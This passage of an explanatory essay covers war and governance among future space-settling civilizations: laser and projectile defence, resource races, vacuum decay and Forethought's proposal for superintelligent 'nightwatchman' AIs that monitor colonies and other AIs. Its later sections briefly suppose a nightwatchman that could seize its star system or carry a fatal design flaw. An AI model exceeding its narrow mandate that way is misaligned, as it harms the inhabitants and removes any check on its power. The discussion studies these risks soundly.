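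Aiming is harder, because the attacker sees the target as it was 2.5 million years ago and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attacker must therefore predict five million years of the target's motion. Stars move predictably enough for this, and so does anything that stays close to them. But a habitat that changed its speed by 100 metres per second just after the light the attacker sees had left it could be anywhere within about 1.7 light years of its expected position when the beam arrived. If the attacker spread the full 10³⁵ watts over that whole area, the light would be less than a tenth as strong as sunlight on Earth.

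Projectiles solve the aiming problem because they can carry sensors and small engines. A projectile could survey the galaxy during the last ten thousand years or more of its flight, choose a target and steer towards it. At 90 or 99 per cent of the speed of light, it needs no explosive. But the light that reveals it arrives first. If that light left the projectile when it was d light years away, and the projectile moves at a fraction v of the speed of light, the defender has d(1/v − 1) years of warning.

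| Distance when spotted | Warning at 90% of light speed | Warning at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years |
| 1,000 light years | 110 years | 10 years |
| 4 light years | 5 months | 15 days |
| 1 light hour | 7 minutes | 36 seconds |

The defender can make the projectile miss instead of destroying it. Lasers can blind its sensors and burn off part of its surface, which pushes it sideways. Space is so empty that a projectile that misses its target will almost certainly hit nothing else. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous review, objects that the push takes a lot of energy, and estimates that making a million-tonne projectile miss by 100 kilometres would take about 10²⁰ joules. But at 90 per cent of light speed, such a projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so the attacker would still use about a million times as much energy as the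 defender.

An attacker could send decoys, make its projectiles swerve at random, or time huge waves of them to arrive together. But the projectiles would run out of fuel for swerving, while lasers powered by stars could keep firing. Detection is the weakest part of the defence, since a cold, dark object might go unnoticed until it was close. Millidge expects, but is not certain, that sensors far outside the galaxy and deliberately scattered dust would reveal most projectiles.

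To occupy a galaxy, the attacker has to send ships that can stop. If its exhaust leaves the engine at half the speed of light, a ship slowing from 90 per cent of light speed must carry 18 tonnes of fuel for every tonne that arrives. The exhaust also points at the defenders, who could watch it for thousands of years. A magnetic sail could save the fuel by pushing against the thin gas between the stars, but the heated gas would glow too. The invaders would then have to build an industry from nothing in a galaxy whose owners had been using its resources for millions of years.

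Millidge therefore expects an attacker to bombard the galaxy for millions of years and then send small probes that could copy themselves among the ruins and build weapons there. The attacker would not see the effect of its first laser strike until five million years after firing.

### What the defender gives up

The defence works only if the defender prepares in advance. Millidge's cautious civilization avoids building anything important near a star. It draws the hydrogen out of its stars and distributes it among billions of habitats, giving each enough fuel for billions of years. The habitats change course at random every few thousand years. The civilization also hides spare factories that stay cold until needed, hunts for enemy probes, and keeps enough weapons to strike back.

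Dispersal uses fuel, and the habitats get less from their hydrogen than they could from an orderly arrangement around stars. It also slows thought, because signals take longer to travel between the parts of a large mind. The fastest and most powerful minds would therefore be dense, which would make them good targets. Millidge doesn't estimate these losses, which would depend on a zone's values. A zone that wanted many separate communities would lose little by scattering them, while one that wanted a single vast mind might lose most of what it cared about.

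A zone could not wait for signs of hostility before it dispersed, because the first sign might be the beam itself. Jervis thought peace was easier to keep when states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Large lasers are hard to classify this way, because a zone could use the same equipment to send power between its own stars, deflect projectiles or attack another galaxy.

Some critics of the argument for defence dominance start from these drawbacks. If the most efficient structures are also the most vulnerable, a zone must do without them to be safe, even if nobody ever attacks. *Ground to Dust* (2025) notes that most designs for structures larger than planets are dense swarms of separate pieces orbiting a star, and examines how collisions in such a swarm can set off further collisions. An attacker might therefore need to break only a few pieces, whose debris would then destroy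 the others. A zone that kept its swarms would have a much lower R than Millidge's dispersed civilization.

Other doubts concern physics. An attacker might find a way to make stars explode or collapse into black holes using few resources. Wormholes, if they exist, could give an invader short supply lines, but they would also help defenders send reinforcements. The anonymous review adds that to assume two equal civilizations is already to assume a stalemate, and that dispersed habitats would be harder to hide than Millidge implies because they give off as much heat as concentrated ones. It still concludes that defence probably has the advantage between galaxies.

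### When the advantage shrinks

Millidge accepts that a surprise attack could devastate a civilization that had not dispersed. The zones would probably be most exposed soon after a division, while they were still building around their stars. A zone that expected its neighbour to become hostile would do best to attack before the neighbour had dispersed its habitats, even if conquest would be hopeless later. This is the danger Jervis saw in a first-strike advantage.

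Millidge also finds that the defender's advantage is much smaller between neighbouring stars. At a distance of four light years, the attacker's information about a habitat's position is only eight years old when the laser beam arrives. In that time, a habitat that changed its speed by 100 metres per second would be at most 25 million kilometres off its expected path. If the attacker spread the output of a single star over the whole area the habitat could have reached, the light would be about 140 times as strong as sunlight on Earth. The habitat would therefore need to change its speed by much more to survive.

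The swap in which Earl and Andy each own stars in the other's galaxy makes them close neighbours. They can punish a broken promise within years, but they can also attack each other just as quickly. Giving each galaxy to a single zone makes borders safer but promises harder to enforce.

### Attackers who do not want territory

The most important exception for value zones is an attacker who fights for reasons other than gain. Millidge calls such wars "irrational" and expects them to be rare. Millidge's example of a rational civilization is an AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. It would leave its neighbours alone, because it does not mind what they do with their galaxies and a war would use up more material than it could capture.

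A zone might mind a great deal. Suppose that A, which protects animals, thinks that each unit of resources B uses does h times as much harm as the same unit would do good in A's hands. Taking B's galaxy is then worth (1 + h)G to A, because it also ends the harm, and the defence B needs rises to

s ≥ (1 + h)/R.

When R is 10, B has to spend 20 per cent of its resources on defence if h is 1, and all of them if h is 9. When R is 1,000, 1 per cent is enough even if h is 9, so a strong defence can deter an attacker who strongly disapproves of the defender. It cannot deter a zone whose only aim is to prevent suffering. Such a zone has no better use for its resources than stopping others from causing suffering, so it would count the resources it spent on a war as a loss only if it could prevent more suffering some other way. B would be safe from such a zone only if the zone lacked the means to win.

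If the attacker, A, objected to B's activities, it might count the attack as a success without winning. Constant bombardment would force B to stay dispersed and make its galaxy less productive. Millidge accepts that such a siege could go on almost indefinitely.

Rob Wiblin, who retold Millidge's analysis in 2026, gives two reasons why even an ideological attacker might hold back. It could probably use fewer resources to change the other side's behaviour through negotiation or trade, and a war visible across the universe might bring in other civilizations against it. The first reason is stronger, because both sides gain if the defender gives up something it hardly values and the attacker saves the resources it would have used in a war. The second reason involves coalitions, which Millidge's analysis leaves out. If defence has the advantage, civilizations that came to the defender's aid would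 have as much trouble hurting the attacker as the attacker has hurting the defender.

The Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* argues that populations scattered through space will grow apart in ideology and find each other's motives harder to understand. But different values give a zone a reason for war only if it cares what happens outside its borders.

### A division that nobody can revise

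In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a Forethought essay, MacAskill concludes that if conquest is never worthwhile, whoever holds a star system first can keep it. Defensive advantages have been temporary in the past because attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches. But once a civilization has discovered every possible technology, no new weapon will appear that can overcome its defenses. Zones could still sell or give away stars, but what each had to offer would depend on what it received at the start.

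The first allocation would therefore matter a great deal, and MacAskill gives several ways it could go badly. Under "finders keepers", the groups with the most power when settlement began could keep that power forever. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Even a more principled procedure could rest on a mistake that nobody could later correct by force.

The allocation might also happen quickly. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and the galaxies beyond it. Each craft could carry an AI and tiny robots to build industry on arrival. Wiblin expects the land grab to last a few million years, after which the borders would hardly move.

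Defence dominance thus makes borders safer once space has been divided, but it also intensifies the contest beforehand. In Fearon's model, states hold out longer for good terms when an agreement will last longer, and an agreement dividing space might last for as long as there are stars. A group that feared a poor share would have reason to send its spacecraft before the talks ended. Millidge expects short wars in galaxies that two groups reach at about the same time, before either has built its defences.

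### Strong defence also protects violators

The advantage that protects a zone from its neighbours also protects it from punishment. If R is 1,000 and a violator devotes 1 per cent of its galaxy's resources to defence, the others would have to use ten galaxies' worth of resources to overpower it. A coalition of twenty galaxies would have to give up half its resources to stop one violator. The Course Correct observes that a country's strong defences at home do not help it against a rival whose own defences are stronger.

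A zone deciding whether to break an agreement compares its gain from cheating, g, with its loss from later punishment, c. The effect of strong defence on g and c depends on the agreement.

- **Borders.** A zone that wants only resources loses by attacking, so g is negative. It stays at home even if nobody would punish it, and no amount of delay makes a difference.
- **Trades.** A zone can still gain by taking what it was promised and giving nothing in return. The others can stop trading with it, as before, but they can no longer take what it owes them by force.
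- **Conduct inside a zone.** The gain from breaking a limit on conduct is whatever the zone wanted to do in the first place, and defence does not reduce it. But c no longer includes any serious threat of invasion. If the zone also needs nothing from outside, c is close to zero.

Border agreements therefore survive, at least between galaxies and among zones that do not fight over values. But an agreement to spare animals, or not to create minds that suffer, can no longer be backed by the threat of force. Forethought warns that under defence dominance the rest of the universe might be unable to punish or even stop a civilization that created suffering on an astronomical scale.

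Bombardment would be a poor substitute for invasion. A zone that planned to break the rules could disperse beforehand, and many of the shots that hit would kill the inhabitants the agreement was meant to protect. Dispersal would also make violations harder to detect. Millidge describes a well-defended galaxy as looking from outside like an even haze of waste heat. Other zones could tell roughly how much energy it used, but not whether that energy supported happy or miserable lives.

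A zone with strong defences could exploit this safety for extortion by threatening to mistreat animals that another zone cared about. The other zones could refuse to pay, and if they were known never to pay, the extorter would gain nothing from the threat. But they could not rescue the animals if the extorter carried out the threat anyway.

Forethought considers it a statistical certainty that some civilizations would go badly wrong, because cultures across billions of galaxies, each with millions of star systems, would slowly drift away from those of their original settlers. If the chance were one in a million per galaxy, a billion galaxies would produce about a thousand such civilizations. This assumes that cultures in different galaxies drift independently. Dividing space into a few zones with fixed constitutions would make drift less likely, but one cruel constitution could then govern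 millions of galaxies.

Strong defence removes the mutual vulnerability that Singleton and Taylor credited for the success of Ostrom's villagers. Zones that wanted enforceable limits on each other's conduct might have to restore some of that vulnerability, for instance by keeping valuable stars within each other's reach or by limiting their defences. This would make it easier to punish a zone for breaking the rules, but it would also leave zones that kept the rules easier to rob.

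## Harms that cannot be punished afterwards

Making zones easier to punish helps only if the fear of punishment can stop them from doing harm. Forethought's essay on the trade with Andromeda describes three harms that this fear may not prevent. Groups might burn up much of what they want in a race to claim it, one group might destroy everything within reach, or a group might create vast suffering in a region that nobody else can enter.

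### The race for resources

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled settlers who spread from star to star. They send out "seeds", spacecraft that start colonies, and each colony grows for a while before launching its own seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty star systems, so whoever lands in one first keeps it.

If the settlers at the front are growing in number, some of them could give up part of that growth to move faster, for instance by launching sooner. Their descendants would reach the empty stars first and become the new front. This continues until the front cannot move any faster without dying out. By then, on average, only one of the seeds launched from each star survives to found a colony, so if each colony launches a million seeds, 999,999 fail. Hanson compared the process to a wildfire that turns the easy kindling to ash and leaves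 only what burns too slowly to be worth the time.

Hanson assumed that settlers' values vary, that colonies choose their own strategies, and that the race lasts long enough for selection to dominate. The last assumption is doubtful, because the expansion of space limits how far anyone can go. The race also need not favour groups that care only about expanding. A probe must already carry enough information to build a whole industry, so instructions to create happy societies later would add almost nothing to its weight. A group that wanted such societies could race as fast as anyone and stop when there was nothing left to claim, though it would still burn resources until then.

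How much it burned would depend on how far extra resources help a group win. Suppose N equal groups compete for territory worth V, and each group's share depends on its effort as in Hirshleifer's model, with decisiveness m. Together they spend

mV(N − 1)/N.

If m is 1, two groups waste half the value of the territory and ten groups waste 90 per cent. If m is 0.1, two groups waste 5 per cent and ten groups waste 9 per cent.

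Near the speed of light, extra energy soon seems to bring little benefit. A probe travelling at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light needs about 3.5 times the energy of one at 99 per cent and, ignoring the expansion of space, reaches a galaxy a billion light years away 9 million years sooner. Going from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent takes another 3.3 times the energy and saves less than a million years. But if the first to arrive takes everything, even a short lead is very valuable, and a group can also spend resources on sending more probes. Forethought considers it very unclear how much a race would waste.

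Punishment cannot restore a star that someone has burned, and the offender may be impossible to catch. In a March 1998 mailing-list message, Hanson pointed out that an effective system of property rights would slow settlement, so anyone who broke the rules would get ahead of everyone else. The resources needed to catch them would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

### Acts that could destroy everything

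Jordan Stone has catalogued ways in which one reckless civilization might destroy all the others within reach, though Forethought notes that many of these ways are scientifically uncertain. The clearest example is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it is not, a strong enough disturbance might tip a small region into a lower state. The change would then spread outward at close to the speed of light and destroy every particle it reached. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a civilization with every possible technology could trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

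Vacuum decay would kill the culprit and leave nobody nearby to punish it. A zone that values its own future already has a strong reason to avoid vacuum decay, but it might still take too much risk. Suppose there are 100 equal zones, and an experiment has one chance in a billion of destroying them all. A zone will run the experiment if the results are worth more to it than a billionth of its own territory, although the expected loss to all the zones together is 100 times as large. Like the herders in Hardin's pasture, it ignores the losses it imposes on others. If the zones disagree about the risk, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. A zone that wanted to end all suffering might trigger the decay on purpose.

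### Suffering that outsiders cannot stop

Suffering inside a zone differs from the other two harms because it may not harm outsiders. Only zones that care about the victims would then have a reason to act, and strong defences could keep them out. Threatening to end trade might deter a zone that needed something from its neighbours. But if the threat failed, victims in another galaxy would suffer for millions of years before any response reached them.

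### How small chances add up

Even if each group is very unlikely to cause a disaster, the danger grows with the number of groups. If each has an independent chance p of causing one in a given century, the chance that at least one of N groups does so within T centuries is

1 − (1 − p)^(NT), or about 1 − e^(−pNT) when p is small.

The table assumes that p is one in a billion.

| Independent groups | In one century | In a million years | In a billion years |
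|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 250 million | 0.004% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 1 million | 0.1% | over 99.99% | almost certain |
| 1 billion | 63% | almost certain | almost certain |

Having only a few zones therefore reduces the danger greatly, but only if each zone controls what happens throughout its territory. A zone with a million galaxies counts as a million groups if each galaxy makes its own decisions. Risk also accumulates over time. To keep the total risk below 1 per cent for ten billion years, ten zones would each have to average a risk of less than one in 100 billion per century.

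These calculations assume that the disaster is physically possible. If Binder's estimate is right, the chance that someone deliberately triggers vacuum decay cannot exceed 25 per cent, however many groups there are.

For suffering, by contrast, having more zones makes it more likely that some zone is cruel but limits how much that zone controls. Suppose each zone has one chance in a thousand of becoming cruel. With 1,000 equal zones, an average of one would be cruel, and it would hold a thousandth of all resources. With four equal zones, the chance that any is cruel is only 0.4 per cent, but a cruel one would hold a quarter of all resources. The expected share of resources under cruel rule is 0.1 per cent in both cases.

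### The nightwatchman proposal

In August 2026, Forethought proposed putting an enforcer in every settled star system before anyone can do harm there. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the term "nightwatchman state" for a government that only protects people's rights, enforces contracts and defends against attack. Forethought's nightwatchman would be a superintelligent AI that only protects property rights and prevents acts that could destroy the universe or cause astronomical suffering. The inhabitants would otherwise govern themselves.

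Forethought notes that people had discussed similar ideas for some time. One recent version appears in a supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario in which Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend delaying superintelligence until 2040. The supplement briefly mentions such an AI as a way to stop colonies from seizing others' resources. Forethought extends the AI's task to the other two harms.

The nightwatchman would travel on the probe that founds the colony and keep enough power there that nobody could resist it. To keep that power, it might have to monitor the colony's industry and check every new superintelligent AI. Each of these AIs would have to share the nightwatchman's goals or lack the means to interfere with it.

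The enforcement system would also have to detect forbidden acts, probably by auditing how the colony used its computers and other resources. It would look for superweapons, unauthorized spacecraft and attempts to block its monitoring. The checks could be stricter for more dangerous acts. Forethought would tolerate a few people avoiding taxes, but wants the safeguards against vacuum decay to be extremely robust.

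No probe could leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman, so every new settlement would have one too. The nightwatchman could also enforce limits on the resources a colony used for faster travel, which would curb the race. The system would have to start with the first probe that could win such a race or cause a disaster on this scale, because a rogue colony might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent later. Forethought would allow exceptions for very slow craft and those that cannot reproduce.

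People in different star systems could ask the nightwatchmen to enforce their contracts. Earl and Andy could have the nightwatchman in Andromeda inspect Andy's computers and make him keep his side of the bargain. Enforcement would no longer have to wait millions of years for Earl to respond. Unlike the law merchant, who could only record an unpaid judgment, the nightwatchman could collect it. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes to pay for scientific research or defence against aliens.

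Finally, legitimate authorities could update the code. If people voted for a new prohibition, or someone discovered another way to destroy the universe, the authorities would send the change to every nightwatchman. An update would take 2.5 million years to reach Andromeda, and eventually no update could reach the most distant settlements. Forethought expects few new dangers to be discovered after settlement begins beyond the solar system, because scientists would probably already know which disasters are possible.

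Forethought wants the expected number of nightwatchman failures over the whole future to be well below one. If a billion galaxies each had a million settled star systems, with one nightwatchman per system, there would be 10¹⁵ nightwatchmen. To keep the expected number of failures at 0.01, each could have only a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of ever failing.

Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and formally verified software, whose behaviour engineers have proved mathematically, could make this possible. Copying protects well against random damage. If each of five copies of a stored bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, a majority will be wrong about once in 10¹⁷ cases. But backups cannot correct a mistake in the original design.

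### A sovereign in many copies

The arrangement resembles polycentric governance in that the nightwatchmen would be dispersed, each could act without orders from a distant capital, and the inhabitants of each star system would make most of their own rules. But polycentric governance also requires decision centres that are independent and adjust to each other, and the nightwatchmen would all enforce the same code. Since they could compel everyone in their territory and nobody could resist them, they would amount to copies of a single sovereign with limited duties.

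Vincent Ostrom thought a constitution could enforce itself if officials could veto each other and citizens could challenge them in court. The inhabitants of a star system would have no such check on their nightwatchman. Genoa's podestà stayed neutral because he was too weak to take the city alone, but a nightwatchman could take its star system at any time, so its neutrality would depend entirely on its design. People also could not escape it by leaving, the way merchants left Champagne for Bruges, because every probe would carry a copy.

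Hobbes might have approved of such a power, but he did not think subjects could bind their sovereign by contract. Forethought's proposal assumes that engineers can bind a sovereign by building it so that it cannot exceed its duties.

### Objections and replies

Forethought admits that the nightwatchmen could make a bad code permanent. A code that was too broad or too hard to change might block moral progress, while people would evade one that was too narrow or rewrite one that was too easy to change for their own ends. Forethought replies that people should settle the code only after long reflection, and that the alternatives would lock in far more of the future, such as having a single wise AI make every important decision in each star system or letting one group convert the whole universe to its own purposes. This is a good argument for a narrow code, but it does not show that people would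 reflect long enough before adopting one.

Even a narrow code would protect whatever division of property came before it. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to the scenario's epilogue, in which people can sell their claims to space for assets on Earth, so people who are rich today end up with far more galaxies. It compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where most people sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few buyers gained control. It suggests banning such sales or assigning distant regions later. *AI 2040* considers releasing a tenth of all resources now, a tenth in a century and a tenth in a millennium. A nightwatchman could enforce any of these rules, so its design does not determine how resources are divided.

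Forethought also leaves open who would write and amend the code. A group could gain control by making copies of itself if every individual had a vote, and any zone might demand concessions in return for its consent if votes went to zones instead. The longer the code would last, the more reason each side would have to hold out for favourable terms, as in Fearon's model of bargaining.

Identical nightwatchmen might all share a fatal flaw. Forethought suggests building several designs that enforce the same code, but acknowledges that this raises the chance that at least one is defective. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. Using ten designs in different regions makes it much less likely that every nightwatchman fails, but raises the chance that at least one design fails from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. One failure could be enough for vacuum decay to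 destroy everything.

It might be safer to combine different designs in each star system. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a related proposal for keeping peace on Earth, suggests dividing the work so that one system decides what to do, another checks that the decision is within its powers, and a third carries it out. If three designs decided by majority, and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance that at least two were flawed would be about 0.03 per cent. But designs built by similar engineers for the same purpose might well share flaws.

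The surveillance would make life worse for people who value privacy or self-rule. Forethought replies that the surveillance could focus on large industrial facilities and end once galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect each other. Most lives might come after that point, when vacuum decay in one region could no longer reach the others. Forethought concedes that suffering could still occur after the nightwatchmen shut down.

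Preventing suffering would also require more intrusive surveillance than preventing an invasion, because the nightwatchman would have to know what ordinary computers were running. The nightwatchman would need a definition of suffering too, and zones that disagreed about animals or artificial minds might accept a rule on borders long before they agreed on that definition.

Forethought does not think anyone should trust a present-day government with such powers. It thinks people will probably be able to build AI systems that provably do only what the code allows, and calls this a crux. Without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code, Forethought "would probably oppose it".

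### Inspection without a single enforcer

Zones could instead inspect each other, much as irrigators watch their neighbours. Each zone could place AI inspectors in the others' territory. These inspectors would have the power to raise an alarm but not to use force, and they could report only forbidden activity and delete everything else they saw. No single system would then control everyone, and zones could replace an inspector they no longer trusted.

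An alarm helps only if someone can respond in time. If preparing a disaster takes 100 years, a zone more than 50 light years away cannot hear of it and send help before it happens. Even a nearby zone would have to get past the offender's defences. Inspection would therefore work best when zones had neighbouring stars and preparations were slow and visible. Inspection between distant galaxies could reveal cruelty, but not stop it quickly.

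*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a stronger version in which the United States and China each build a night watchman. The Chinese one might oversee the United States and its allies, and the American one the rest of the world. Neither country would have to trust a single system, but the proposal leaves open what would happen if the two disagreed. If one tried to stop an invasion and the other defended the invasion, they would face the same problem as two armed states.

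### Agreeing to wait

People could also postpone settlement. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that new space laws or treaties could require international agreement before anyone travels beyond the solar system or claims resources there. These rules could exempt missions that others had verified to be scientific.

A delay would be much easier to enforce than a rule among galaxies, because everyone would still be in one solar system, where even a signal from Neptune takes only about four hours to reach Earth. Governments could watch for launches and respond through trade, diplomacy or force while the offender was still within reach. They might even be able to correct a small violation by overtaking a slow probe. If someone sent a probe to a star 100 light years away at a tenth of the speed of light, it would take 1,000 years to arrive, and a probe that left 800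 years later at nine tenths of the speed of light would get there first. A probe already travelling close to the speed of light would be much harder to overtake, and one such probe could start the race.

A temporary agreement might also be easier to reach. In the 1960s, countries set up Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, under interim agreements. They started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and these took effect four years after that. According to Forethought, the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

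The Earth-scale night watchman would enforce a delay by blocking early claims to space. The proposal for it includes a hypothetical treaty from 1700 that gave England the rest of the Milky Way in return for parts of Canada. People today would have good reason to reject the treaty, because its signers could not speak for later generations or know what they were giving up. But according to a comment on the proposal, if war is no longer possible, everything depends on what happens when negotiations fail. On Earth, the parties could keep what they already own, but that default can't settle who gets the galaxies, because nobody owns them yet.

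Waiting reduces the resources available, since stars burn fuel and some galaxies recede beyond reach. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Phil Torres, takes the risk of suffering seriously but warns that such worries could delay or prevent a flourishing future in space. A short delay would matter little, since 1,000 years is only a ten-millionth of the ten billion years available. The greater danger is that a temporary ban becomes permanent because some governments prefer it to any division of space.

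Settlement could also proceed in stages. A reader commenting on Forethought's proposal suggests giving people ten times the resources they have now, seeing what goes wrong, then repeating. By the reader's estimate, about seven more steps would give each person a full share of the Sun's energy. People could learn how groups with great power behave while their neighbours were still close enough to intervene. Scientists would also have more time to find out whether vacuum decay is possible. If it is not, nobody would need to build a nightwatchman to prevent it.
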